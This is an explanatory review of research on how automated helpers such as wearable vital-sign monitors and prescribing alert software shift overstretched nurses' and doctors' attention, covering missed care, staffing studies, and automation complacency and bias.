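# How AI helpers change where overstretched carers direct their attention

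## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Hospitals, care homes, clinics and social services often have too few staff hours to meet everyone's needs, so some people go without part of their care. Many of these services now use automated helpers, which are devices or software that do some of the watching, reading or writing carers used to do themselves. For example, a wearable sensor tracks a patient's pulse, a program scores a breast scan, and a language model drafts a reply to a patient's message. The questions about carers' attention are whether they stop looking at the cases the helper covers, whether they spend the time this frees on other people, and what happens when the helper is wrong.

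Suppose one nurse has twelve patients on a surgical ward at two in the morning. Five of them wear a wireless sensor that records heart rate, breathing and oxygen level, and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a threshold. The nurse has to take the other seven patients' readings at the bedside. Two patients might need a visit now, and the nurse has time for only one. The first is a confused man without a sensor who keeps trying to climb out of bed. The second is a woman who had bowel surgery the day before and whose sensor readings are steady. Without the sensor, the nurse would look in on her about every hour.

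The numbers in this scene are invented but not extreme. Ausserhofer, Zander and colleagues (2013) surveyed 33,659 nurses in 12 countries for *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of nursing care left undone in European hospitals* and found an average of 8.4 patients per nurse, from 5.2 in Norway to 12.7 in Germany. Those figures cover the whole day, and there are usually fewer nurses at night. Nurses on general wards measure vital signs by hand only one to three times a day, according to *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms*, and a patient who gets worse at night may go unnoticed until morning.

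So it makes sense that nurses value the sensors most at night. In *Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring with a Wireless Device on a General Ward*, a survey of nurses at a Dutch university hospital, 93% said the device saved time on night shifts, while 57% said it saved none during the day. *Nurses' experiences with inhospital continuous monitoring of vital signs in general wards* (Van Zeist - de Jonge, de Man-van Ginkel and colleagues, 2025), a review of nine studies, quotes a nurse who found it reassuring to walk past, glance at the other patients' readings and decide whom to put first.

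### Missed care and rationing

Missed care is care a person needed that staff left out, cut short or seriously delayed. Implicit rationing happens just before, when individual carers without enough time for everyone decide, without a formal rule, who goes without.

*Rationing of nursing care* (Moradi, Adib-Hajbaghery and colleagues, 2023) illustrates rationing and missed care with a hypothetical surgical nurse who has five patients. Three must be ready for the operating room by ten o'clock, so the nurse prepares them first. Then new admissions arrive and a colleague calls for help with an unconscious patient. The nurse puts off one patient's dressing change until the end of the shift, doesn't give another the advice they should have had before going home, and gives the three who return from surgery only basic care. The nurse's choices are rationing, and the care that is delayed, omitted or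 reduced as a result is missed care.

Explicit rationing follows published criteria, as when a transplant system allocates organs, but nurses rarely have such criteria. Moradi and colleagues point out that hospitals still expect nurses to meet every patient's needs in full, so each nurse has to decide which needs go unmet. Nurses outside hospitals ration care too. In *Bedside Politics and Precarious Care*, Felder, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) describe a Dutch district nurse on a busy weekend shift. An 80-year-old woman had phoned the emergency doctor, worried about her sister's confusion. The nurse and the doctor read the sister's record, judged that she was in no immediate danger, and left the matter until Monday. *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands*, a survey of physicians in internal medicine, found that doctors also ration care, and that trainees do so more.

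Unfinished nursing care has several names because researchers approached it in different ways. Aiken, Clarke and colleagues (2001) surveyed 43,000 nurses for *Nurses' reports on hospital care in five countries*, and Zeleníková et al. (2019) trace the label "nursing care left undone" to that survey. Chiappinotto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2022), in *Antecedents of unfinished nursing care*, instead credit Sochalski, one of Aiken's co-authors, who in 2004 defined tasks left undone as activities that nurses did not finish on their last shift because they lacked the time. A few years later the American researcher Beatrice Kalisch introduced "missed nursing care", which covers any required care that staff omit, in part or in whole, or significantly delay. In Switzerland, Maria Schubert and colleagues used "implicit rationing" for withholding necessary care, or failing to carry it out, because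 of a lack of staff, skills or time.

The choice of definition affects which cases a study counts. If a dressing change is hours late because the ward has run out of dressings, Kalisch's definition includes it. Sochalski's excludes it because time was not the obstacle, and Schubert's excludes it because the ward had enough nurses. Jones, Drach-Zahavy and colleagues write in *Understanding Missed Care* that the subject remains emotionally charged among nurses. This may be because "rationing" implies a choice. Many researchers now prefer the umbrella term "unfinished nursing care", which links the labels as stages of one process in which nurses run short of time, set priorities and leave some care undone.

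Researchers disagree about how deliberately nurses ration care. Moradi and colleagues call rationing planned and reasoned. *Adaptation, modification, and psychometric assessment of a Norwegian version*, which concerns a questionnaire for nursing homes, uses "implicit" to mean that nurses prioritise indirectly and unintentionally. Both probably occur. PSNet's *Missed Nursing Care* (2019), a primer from a US government agency, describes how constant pressure can make omissions feel acceptable until they become routine. It also cites a review of 42 studies in which between 55% and 98% of nurses reported missing at least one item of required care, typically on their last shift. Nurses tend to drop conversation and teaching before drugs and procedures. The same uncertainty will arise with automated helpers, because a nurse may stop visiting monitored patients after thinking it through or without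 ever deciding to, and a log of visits would look the same in both cases.

### Terms for what a helper changes

Seven more terms describe what happens once a helper is in place. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covered case | A patient, scan, message or report that an automated helper is watching, scoring or drafting for | The woman whose sensor records her pulse all night |
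| Checking | A human looking for themselves at a covered case, or at the helper's output about it | The nurse counts her breaths at the bedside, or opens the chart of her readings |
| Withdrawal | A fall in human checking of covered cases after a helper arrives | Hourly visits to her become two a night |
| Reallocation | Freed human attention going to other people or tasks that need it | The nurse sits with the confused man, who has no sensor |
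| Automation complacency | Checking an automated system less often than a stated standard or the best achievable schedule | Ward protocol requires a look at the readings every four hours, and the nurse looks once a shift |
| Automation bias | Following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not point it out | A doctor accepts a wrong dose that prescribing software has suggested |
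| Residual risk | The chance that a covered case still has a serious problem after the helper has done its part | Of every 1,000 scans that software marks as normal, one still shows a cancer |

Withdrawal is a count that implies no blame, while complacency is a judgement made against a standard. Automation bias applies only when the system is wrong or silent. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, from commission, where wrong advice replaces a correct human judgement.

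Research on complacency and automation bias comes largely from aviation and other work with automated systems, but its central finding closely fits an understaffed ward. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice does not cure it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either.

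SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, sets out a serious objection to the whole idea of complacency. Calling an observer complacent requires showing that they looked less often than was optimal, and the optimal rate is very hard to define. Someone who missed a failure may have looked as often as they should have and been unlucky. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses this for a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention between tasks. Nobody has done the equivalent for most care work, so the definition in the table also allows a stated standard, such as a ward's own protocol. A protocol can be wrong, though, and a nurse who departs from it may be helping the patients.

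### Four things that can follow

The hope is that attention moves to people who need it more. In *Impact of Remote Patient Monitoring Systems on Nursing Time*, observers followed thirty nurses through morning, evening and night shifts, half on a ward with remote monitoring and half on an ordinary ward. The nurses with monitors spent 56% less time checking vital signs and 43% more on patient care, though they also spent 15% more on documentation. This is encouraging, but the study compared two wards rather than one ward before and after monitoring began, and the nurses on the monitored ward were more experienced (on nights they averaged ten years against five). We also can't tell from the "patient care" figure whether the neediest patients received any of the extra time.

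Patients can also lose attention if managers respond to the saved time by employing fewer people. Ausserhofer and colleagues describe austerity measures and hiring freezes that stopped European hospitals from recruiting nurses even where candidates were available, and a manager under that pressure has an obvious reason to use the saved hours to cover for missing staff. A study that follows individual nurses could miss this loss. For example, if four nurses look after 24 patients and each spends four hours of the shift at the bedside, the patients get 16 hours between them, or 40 minutes each. If a helper then lets each nurse spend five hours at the bedside and the hospital removes one post, the study would record a 25% rise in each remaining nurse's bedside time, but the patients would get only 15 hours between them, or 37.5 minutes each.

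A third possibility is that the machine takes up the attention it was supposed to free. Nurses in the Dutch survey listed connecting patients, calibrating devices, replacing parts and troubleshooting as daytime chores. Van Zeist - de Jonge and colleagues found that alarms, especially false ones, were the biggest drawback nurses reported. Attention can also shift in less obvious ways. *Three Years of Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring on the General Surgical Ward* is an interview study of nurses long used to the system. Most of them liked it, but some had come to look only at the numbers instead of examining the patient. Constant readings could also make nurses less alert. When they calculated a warning score three times a day, they always noted a change in it, but they noticed changes less once the figures were permanently on display.

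The helper may also change very little. Staff keep doing their old rounds alongside it, and after a while few people consult it. *Process Evaluation of a Wireless Wearable Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring Intervention* describes two wards that came close to this. The hospital added the sensors but kept the routine manual measurements, which increased the nurses' workload. Adherence to the new way of working declined over time, more on the internal medicine ward than on the surgical one. A ward can have several of these outcomes at once, or different ones during the day and at night.

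### When less checking is the right response

On a short-staffed ward, visiting one patient means not visiting another, so cutting back on some visits isn't necessarily negligent. Suppose the night nurse can make 24 bedside visits, two to each of twelve patients, and sensors monitor five of those patients. If the sensors catch most of what a visit would catch, the nurse can visit each monitored patient once instead of twice and give the five freed visits to the other seven. This halves the checks on monitored patients, but the ward is probably safer, because the visits given up would mostly have duplicated the sensors, and the extra ones go to patients who have no other monitoring. How far to take this depends on the residual risk and on the harm a missed problem would do, which one can at least roughly calculate.

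The argument weakens if a visit does more than the helper does, and it usually does. Most sensors in the studies that van Zeist - de Jonge and colleagues reviewed measured too few vital signs for a full early warning score. A nurse who comes to take a blood pressure also sees that the drip has run dry or that the patient is frightened. If nurses stop visiting because a sensor now sends the blood pressure by radio, those observations are lost too, although no one decided to give them up. Nurses in the review insisted on their own clinical assessment for roughly this reason, and some feared losing contact with patients.

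Formally keeping every check does not guarantee safety either. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively and stay alert to automation bias. *Beyond Automation* argues that a human presence does not achieve this by itself, since a clinician without the time or information to challenge a system's output merely confirms it. A hospital could record a signature on every case while its staff do very little checking in the sense used here.

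### Three measurements

We can judge a fall in carers' checking only if we know how large it was, what they did with the time instead, and what happened when the AI helper made a mistake.

To measure how far checking falls, researchers need to count checks on the same ward before and after the helper arrives, separately for the cases it covers and those it doesn't. Without the uncovered cases, a general decline caused by a bad winter or two resignations would look like an effect of the helper. The method of counting also matters. *Strengthening tRansparent reporting of reseArch on uNfinished nursing CARE* notes that researchers have traditionally measured unfinished care by surveying nurses, although some have begun to use electronic health records. Records are imperfect too, because a nurse who glances through a doorway leaves no entry.

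Tracing saved time means adding up staff hours across the whole ward and recording which patients and tasks they went to. The saved time may not go to bedside care. *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used*, a study of Italian wards, cites a project that cut the time nurses spent collecting and preparing surgical materials by 55%, but notes that such projects do not show that all the recovered time becomes direct nursing care.

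The helper's errors are the hardest to study, because a good helper makes few of them. Average results can look excellent even if staff catch none of its mistakes. If 100 patients a year deteriorate on a ward and the monitor misses one such case in 200, the ward will see a miss about once every two years. If a nurse happens to be in the room when it occurs, the staff will conclude that the arrangement works. To learn how often a human would catch a miss, researchers have to pool data from many wards, or plant errors in simulated cases and count how many the staff find.

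## Hospital wards short of nurses: what is left undone first

To tell whether an AI helper changes which patients and tasks nurses attend to, we need to know which ones they put off before they had it.

### What nurses report leaving out

Griffiths, Recio‐Saucedo and colleagues (2018), in *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care*, reviewed 18 studies of staffing and missed care in hospitals. Sixteen surveyed nursing staff and two surveyed patients. Three of the questionnaires had been used widely enough for the reviewers to rank the tasks they listed.

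| Questionnaire | What it asks about | Missed most often | Missed least often |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERNCA (32 tasks) | The nurse's last seven working days | Emotional and psychological support; assessing newly admitted patients | Catheters for incontinence; changing bed linen |
| MISSCARE (24 tasks) | How often anyone on the unit misses the task | Walking patients; mouth care | Bedside blood sugar tests; vital signs |
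| RN4CAST (13 tasks) | The nurse's last shift | Comforting and talking with patients; teaching patients and families | Treatments and procedures; skin care |

The three lists agree fairly well. In Germany, 82% of nurses said they had left comforting or talking with patients undone on their last shift. In Switzerland, 41% said they had sometimes or often withheld emotional support during the past week. The reviewers also scored every task from 0 (missed most often) to 100 (missed least often). The median score was 20 for planning and communication and 65 for clinical care. Some clinical tasks are still among the most often missed, especially slow physical work such as cleaning patients' mouths and turning them in bed. Between 16% and 35% of staff reported that even vital signs, which are close to the bottom of the MISSCARE list, went unmeasured.

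In the BERNCA ranking, which comes from a single Swiss study, nurses skipped monitoring they themselves felt was necessary (11th of 32) more often than monitoring a physician had prescribed (19th). This difference matters for automated monitoring. The chart shows when a physician's order wasn't carried out, but not when a nurse felt a patient needed watching and didn't act on it.

Fourteen of the 18 studies found significantly more missed care where staffing was lower. In the largest, which covered 31,627 nurses in 12 European countries, nurses with more than 11.5 patients had 26% higher odds of leaving something undone than nurses with six or fewer. Griffiths and colleagues calculated that one of the largest effects, a 66% reduction in the odds between the worst-staffed and best-staffed wards, meant a fall from 89% of nurses missing something to 75%. They concluded that low staffing does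 not account for most missed care. This may go a little too far, because the measure treats a nurse who skipped one conversation the same as a nurse who skipped ten tasks, so the percentage can stay high while missed care falls. Hiring more support workers mostly made no difference or was associated with more missed care.

Every study in the review depended on people's memory and opinion, which is a more basic problem. A nurse who feels overworked may both remember more omissions and describe staffing as worse, which would make the two seem linked even if they were not linked on the ward. The two studies based on patients' reports did not clearly confirm what nurses said.

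### What the timestamps show

Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs*, studied 32 medical and surgical wards in one English hospital from April 2012 to March 2015, using records that staff had made in the course of their work. Staff entered vital signs into an electronic system, and the hospital's protocol set the time of the next reading from the patient's National Early Warning Score, which rises as the vital signs become more abnormal. A patient who scored 0 was due another reading within 12 hours, and a patient who scored 2 within six.

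The researchers called a reading delayed if it was overdue by more than a third of the planned interval, and missed if it was overdue by more than two-thirds. A reading due in an hour was delayed after 80 minutes and missed after 100. They then matched nearly 2.9 million sets of vital signs with rosters showing how many hours registered nurses and nursing assistants had worked on each ward each day.

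31% of readings were delayed, including 17% late enough to count as missed. The share missed ranged from under 6% on two surgical wards to 45% on a neurological rehabilitation ward. Staff missed 44% of readings for patients who scored above 5 and so had a much higher risk of cardiac arrest or death within a day.

Nurses probably watched the sicker patients more closely than the others but fell further short of what the protocol asked for them. The definition of a missed reading makes it hard to judge whether the sickest patients were neglected. A reading due every hour counts as missed after 100 minutes, while one due every 12 hours counts as missed only after 20 hours. If nurses saw an hourly patient every 101 minutes, they would miss every reading but still check that patient about seven times as often as a 12-hourly patient seen exactly on schedule.

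Direct observation in Kenya showed a similar pattern. In *Delivery of care in high mortality hospital settings* (Imam, Maina and colleagues, 2025), trained observers watched the care of 597 newborns in eight hospital units, where one nurse had between 10 and 38 babies on an average shift. Nurses gave the most unstable babies 33% of the care that guidelines called for, and the most stable ones 35%. The unstable babies needed more care, so a similar share meant they received more, but they still missed about two-thirds of the nursing care they should have had.

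On the English wards, staffing made a small difference. One more registered-nurse hour per patient per day was associated with 1.7% fewer missed readings, and one more assistant hour with 4.6% fewer. For the sickest patients, more registered nurses helped by a similar amount (1.8%), but more assistants made no difference. On a 24-bed ward, an extra registered-nurse hour per patient means one more nurse on duty around the clock, which by these figures would cut missed readings among the sickest patients from 44% to about 43%.

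Redfern and colleagues infer that most departures from the schedule have causes other than staffing levels, and that the main one is probably nurses' own judgement. The intervals between readings are based on expert opinion, without direct evidence, and a nurse may reasonably decide to let a patient sleep. Some patients were also off the ward for a scan or an operation when their reading was due, and the researchers couldn't separate out these cases.

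### Staffing and deaths

In a companion study, *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018) examined whether low staffing put patients' lives at risk. They followed the same 138,133 admissions on the same wards, and 4.1% ended in death. The hazard of death (the rate at which patients die over time) rose by 3% for each of the first five days on which a ward had fewer registered-nurse hours per patient than its own average. It rose by 4% for a day of below-average assistant staffing. But the hazard was also higher when patients had more assistant hours than usual, while extra registered-nurse hours went with fewer deaths across the full range of staffing levels.

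This is stronger evidence than a comparison between hospitals because the study compared each ward with itself, so the result doesn't just reflect some wards having sicker patients and fewer nurses. The low staffing came before the deaths, and the results held after adjusting for diagnosis, age, other illnesses and the first early warning score. Weekends and influenza didn't explain them either. But the study was observational and covered only one hospital, and something else that varies from day to day could have affected both staffing and deaths.

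The study also doesn't show what the nurses failed to do, or whether the patients who died were the ones with missed readings. An extra registered-nurse hour was associated with about 2% fewer missed readings but 3% fewer deaths, so missed readings alone are unlikely to explain the difference in deaths. Nurses may notice problems in other ways, or respond to them faster when they have time.

The result for assistants is relevant to automated helpers. Griffiths and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that registered nurses on wards with many assistants may spend less time with patients and have fewer chances to notice something between scheduled readings. If they are right, human helpers have already taken over routine contact on wards and left the most skilled observers with less time around patients.

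### How nurses decide what can wait

Timestamps show which readings were late, but not why a nurse chose one bed over another. For *Exploring the complex realities of nursing work in Kenya* (2023), Mbuthia, Brownie and colleagues interviewed 47 nurses and nurse managers and spent 57 hours observing in three public hospitals. Nurses treated giving drugs, dressing wounds, writing records and monitoring critically ill patients as work they had to do, and gave up personal care, health education and conversation. Some avoided patients' questions because answering would slow them down.

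Nurses in the Kenyan hospitals also prioritized the sickest patients. One manager described starting with those too ill to do anything for themselves, then dressing the worst wounds and leaving the milder ones for another day. Nurses left stable patients to relatives or students, and some shift handovers covered only the acutely ill. Another manager said a nurse might want to observe a patient four times but manage only two.

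Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) heard a similar account when they interviewed 27 nurses from seven large hospitals in China in April and May 2026 for *Task Allocation Under High Workload*. The nurses put vital signs, changes in a patient's condition and key drugs first, and psychological support and health education were the first tasks left undone. But even the priority tasks were not always done properly. One nurse recalled giving a drug without time to check its effects fully, and felt guilty afterwards. Her account led the researchers to qualify their initial conclusion that nurses protected safety tasks.

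Even in intensive care, where every patient is seriously ill, some patients have to wait. López Cárdenas, Gil Vidal and colleagues (2023), in *Care Perceptions in two ICU Nursing Care Delivery Models*, studied two units in a hospital in Medellín, Colombia. Staff went to unstable patients first, and one assistant described staying in a single cubicle all day while the other patients got less care. Staff regarded comfort, family support, record-keeping and some surveillance as secondary. Neglecting these tasks could have serious results. One unit had a case of pneumonia after a year without any, and a review found that staff had sometimes skipped mouth care.

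In the interviews, Kenyan nurses counted record-keeping among the tasks they had to do, while the Colombian staff and some of the Chinese nurses left it until last. So staff can put off a task even when it leaves a record. All three groups put urgent and timed treatment first, and patients who seemed stable usually waited.

A severe enough shortage can upset even this order. In the Kenyan newborn units that Imam and colleagues observed, students, mothers and a few others did 36% of the expected care, and another 32% was not done. Unsupervised students and mothers also played a large part in caring for clinically unstable babies. As in the surveys, staff often left out conversation. In an earlier observational study of Kenyan units, *Missed nursing care in newborn units*, staff explained a baby's illness to the mother or taught her safe feeding on fewer than half of the occasions when they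 should have.

### Being answerable and being overloaded

If nurses protect the tasks that someone may ask about, those who expect to explain themselves should miss less care. Suliman, Drach-Zahavy and colleagues tested this with 105 nurses on ten wards of an Israeli hospital (*Understanding missed nursing care through felt accountability focus and task complexity*, 2025). In a survey after each of three different shifts, the nurses reported how far they had expected to explain their results to someone such as the head nurse, how far they had expected to explain their decisions, how complex the work had been and what care they had missed.

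Neither accountability for decisions nor accountability for results predicted missed care by itself. Nurses who expected to explain their decisions missed less care on complex shifts, and nurses who expected to explain their results missed less on simple shifts. Each effect accounted for only about 2% of the variation in missed care. The paper also reports confidence intervals whose signs contradict its coefficients, so the finding needs repeating before any hospital bases a policy on it. The nurses' own ratings of their workload predicted missed care more consistently.

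A larger American study of newborn intensive care also linked missed care to nurses' perceived workload. According to AJMC's *NICU Nurses More Likely to Miss Tasks Due to Increased Workload* (2025), 257 nurses in ten units reported on 1,468 infants over 5,403 shifts. Near the end of each shift, they rated its mental and physical demands, time pressure and effort, for a total of up to 80 points. A five-point rise went with 1.27 times the odds of missing some care for a given infant. Higher workload went with more missed care in all 17 of the study's models, while having two infants instead of one made a significant difference in only two.

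These nurses most often missed hourly checks of intravenous lines and assessments of the infant. Most hourly checks find nothing wrong, which makes them easy to put off. How sick the infant was may have made little difference. Ohio State University's *How nurses rate daily job difficulty plays key role in patient care* describes an earlier study that found little connection between the severity of infants' conditions and missed care.

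Perceived workload should be interpreted cautiously, since a nurse who has just missed several tasks may well rate the shift as harder. AJMC describes the missed-care measure as calculated from electronic records, but also mentions that reporting missed care might have changed the nurses' behaviour, so the nurses probably reported both their workload and the care they missed. *Patient‐Count and Perceived Workload Associations With Missed Nursing Care*, an Italian study of 480 shift records from 196 nurses, had less clear results. Seven measures of workload together predicted missed care, but the strongest one, the pace and quantity of work, was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several measures.

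### What this predicts about automated helpers

Nurses under pressure go to patients who look unstable and put off those who look stable or whom someone else is watching. A helper that displays steady readings or a low risk score makes a patient seem both stable and watched. We should therefore expect nurses to visit that patient later and less often than an equally ill patient without a helper, and the gap to be widest when the ward is busiest. They will probably skip the checks that nobody ordered first, along with any conversation or mouth care that would have happened during the visit.

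The English timestamps make it more plausible that a helper could change who gets checked even if the number of nurses stays the same. Adding a nurse around the clock would barely change the number of missed readings, and the researchers attribute most of the lateness to judgement, for which a helper supplies information.

The prediction may be wrong for several reasons. Helpers also raise alarms, which would move some patients up the queue. Nurses may distrust the readings, or do fixed rounds whatever the screen shows. A ward with time to spare has little or no queue. Even if the prediction is right, the patients may be no worse off. Wearable monitors allow the most direct test, since a ward can have patients with and without them at the same time. But if a hospital cut nursing posts because of the helper, everyone would wait longer and the comparison would be less clear.

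### A survey that measured AI support and missed care

For *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues surveyed 210 intensive-care nurses in six hospitals in the Egyptian governorate of Beni Suef between December 2024 and February 2025. The nurses rated how often they missed each of 38 kinds of care, and said whether they had received training or support in using AI tools. About 81% had received such training or support.

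Nurses without training or support scored about 12 points lower for missed care, on a scale from 38 to 190, after adjustment for experience, education and other factors. A lower score means less missed care, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082, with a confidence interval from 25 points lower to 1.5 points higher). A summary table later in the paper gives a significant result in the opposite direction. That result appears to be left over from an earlier analysis, since the researchers describe correcting the coding and rerunning the regressions.

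Even a clear result would not have tested the prediction. Nurses had to have used some AI-related tool already to enter the study, so there was no comparison group without AI. Their training does not show which tools they used or how often, and the researchers had no system logs to check. They also didn't measure workload or staffing. Of the 14 nurses they interviewed, 12 thought AI-related tools could help reduce missed care, but some of the examples were barcode scanners and infusion pumps with built-in limits, which the researchers did not class as AI.

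The missed-care score also doesn't show which patients missed care, because it adds up omissions across all of a nurse's patients. If alerts led a nurse to skip ten checks on patients monitored by the software and make ten extra checks on other patients, the nurse's attention would have shifted as predicted, but the score could stay the same.

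## Prescribing with software that checks for errors

Many hospitals and clinics use prescribing software that warns doctors when an order could harm the patient. The software can also record when a doctor looks up a drug, so researchers can measure whether people check orders less when the software checks them too. David Lyell, Enrico Coiera and their colleagues in Sydney published the first experiment of this kind on drug alerts between 2017 and 2019. It imitated the rule-based software of the time, which shows a standard warning when an order breaks a rule. The experiment predates the language models that many carers now use.

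### The simulated prescriptions

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. For each patient, the student read a short history and entered a list of drugs into a simulated prescribing system, leaving out any order they thought was an error. Every list contained one order that would harm the patient, for example because two drugs interacted or the dose was wrong. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The students could look up the information they needed to find each error in a standard drug reference on the same system.

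Three of the patients had no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three, the system showed a correct alert on the harmful order. For the remaining three, it showed no alert on the harmful order and a false one on a safe drug. To clear an alert, a student had to remove the drug or give a reason for keeping it. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check in the drug reference. But the alerts were wrong for half of the patients who had them.

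The researchers also varied how demanding the work was. In each condition, one patient had a list of three drugs, and another had a list of eight, with more symptoms, test results and other facts to compare them with. A third patient also had three drugs, but the student was interrupted while reading about a drug and had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before going on.

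An omission error was failing to spot the harmful order, and a commission error was leaving out a safe drug. In the wrong-alert condition, that drug was the one with the false warning.

| Error and type of list | No software | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, short list | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Omission, short list with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Omission, long list | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
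| **Omission, all lists** | **49.1%** | **8.3%** | **77.8%** |
| Commission, short list | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Commission, short list with interruption | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Commission, long list | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |
| **Commission, all lists** | **7.4%** | **5.3%** | **64.3%** |

Correct alerts cut missed errors from 49% to 8%. Students who still missed errors had overridden the alert, often because the patient already took the drug or needed it for the condition in question. Wrong alerts raised missed errors to 78%, so the students did worse with faulty software than with none. A false warning also led them to leave out a safe drug 64% of the time. Neither the interruption nor the longer list made them significantly more likely to follow wrong alerts.

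At these rates, such software would still reduce missed errors overall if it flagged more than about 41% of harmful orders. If it flagged 95%, students would miss about 12% of harmful orders, compared with 49% without it. Lyell and colleagues point out that people may check even less when software is more reliable. But even if students missed every unflagged error, they would miss only about 13% of harmful orders in total. Patients with unflagged errors would be worse off, though, because students working without software would have caught about half of those errors.

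The experiment can't show what happens when software misses an error and gives no alert, because whenever this system missed an error, it also flagged a safe drug. A student who removed the flagged drug may have thought this solved the problem.

### What the students looked up

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the system's logs to find out which drug references the students had opened and for how long. They left out interrupted cases because the interruptions came while students were checking.

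| | No software | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the reference for the harmful drug | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Missed the error after opening it | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Missed the error without opening it | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |
| Share of task time spent viewing references | 34.0% | 18.2% | 26.6% |

Students spent a smaller share of their time on references when they had alerts of either kind, and a smaller share was associated with more errors. Those who missed the harmful order had spent 24.7% of their time on references, compared with 28.4% for those who found it. Among students with wrong alerts, those who left out the safe drug had spent 23.6%, compared with 29.7% for those who did not. These viewing times are estimates from a statistical model and cover only cases in which the student opened at least one reference.

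When the alerts were correct, students who didn't open the reference missed hardly any more errors than those who did, because the alerts had already identified them.

When the software gave wrong alerts, students looked up the harmful drug only a third as often as they did without software. But in 48.9% of cases they opened the reference for the safe drug that the software had flagged, about as often as they looked up the harmful drug without software. The alert seems to have largely determined which drug they checked.

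Fewer lookups explain only part of the extra errors. If students without software had looked up the harmful drug as rarely as they did with wrong alerts, and nothing else had changed, their rate of missed errors would have risen from 47% to about 54%. With wrong alerts it was 77%, so most of the increase came from something a log of lookups doesn't record. Without software, some students probably recognised a dangerous order from memory or by comparing it with the patient's history, and they may have tried less hard to do so with alerts. Others opened the right page and still missed the problem, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". In a separate analysis of the same experiment, which Lyell and colleagues cite, students who missed the harmful order had a lower mental load than those who found it. A hospital that counted only lookups or bedside visits could therefore underestimate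 how much less attention its staff were paying.

The researchers think it very likely that checking less caused errors. The experiment gives good evidence that alerts changed how much students checked, because each student worked both with and without them, in random order. But the students chose which references to open. A student who already suspected a drug would have been more likely both to look it up and to leave it out, so the link between lookups and errors may be partly due to those suspicions.

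Working doctors may also behave differently. The 120 students had no deadline or real patients, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing. An experienced doctor would recognise more errors without looking them up. But every list in the experiment contained a harmful order. On a ward, where most orders are safe, looking up a drug would seldom reveal a problem, so doctors would have less reason to do it.

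### Does a heavier workload make people check less?

Researchers disagree about how much workload matters. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, linked complacency to having several tasks competing for attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research again and found automation bias in single tasks too. In these tasks people were usually diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and the advice was hard to verify. They concluded that the bias depends on mental load, which can be high even when a person has only one task. The evidence was patchy because studies reported the bias in very different ways and few tested its significance against a control condition.

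Both reviews can be right, because checking can be burdensome for different reasons. When a nurse has twelve patients, each glance at a monitor takes time from another patient. A doctor writing a single prescription doesn't have that problem, but must read the drug's entry and compare it with the patient's illnesses, test results and other drugs to confirm that it is safe. Relying on the machine saves work in both cases, and whether that is worth the risk depends partly on how often the machine is wrong. An overstretched carer may have both other people waiting and advice that takes effort to check.

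The prescribing experiment supports Lyell and Coiera on one point, since wrong alerts misled students even though they had one main task and plenty of time. But it doesn't show that a heavier load makes the bias worse. With longer lists, the share of time students spent on references fell from 33.6% to 19.5%, yet they made no more automation bias errors. The long lists may not have been hard enough to make a difference, since students without software missed almost as many errors on short lists as on long ones. The interruptions may also have been too easy to recover from, because the half-finished order stayed on the screen.

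The students who missed errors had a lower mental load, but perhaps because relying on the software made the task feel easier, so this isn't clear evidence against the load explanation.

### Alert overrides in primary care

Alert fatigue is a common explanation for why clinicians dismiss so many warnings. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined whether it comes from having too much to process or from growing used to the same alert. They analysed records from 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts between January 2010 and June 2013.

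Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% fall in the likelihood that a clinician would accept one. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 per visit accepted 16% of them, while the others accepted 27%. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year were no more likely to override alerts. Growing used to an alert didn't seem to explain the overrides either, since acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no general decline over time.

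This is weaker evidence against the workload explanation than it appears, because the number of visits a year depends partly on how many hours a clinician works. A part-time doctor with a crowded clinic would count as having a light workload. Ancker and colleagues also had no data on time pressure, interruptions or multitasking. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians described time pressure as one cause of alert fatigue, along with information overload and badly timed alerts. One clinician explained that updating a patient's resuscitation status was not a priority when they had opened the chart for another purpose.

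An override also doesn't show that a clinician failed to check, because the clinician may have looked into the warning and found it irrelevant. Ancker and colleagues couldn't separate these cases from automatic dismissals. The clinicians in their study accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, and once they had overridden an alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats.

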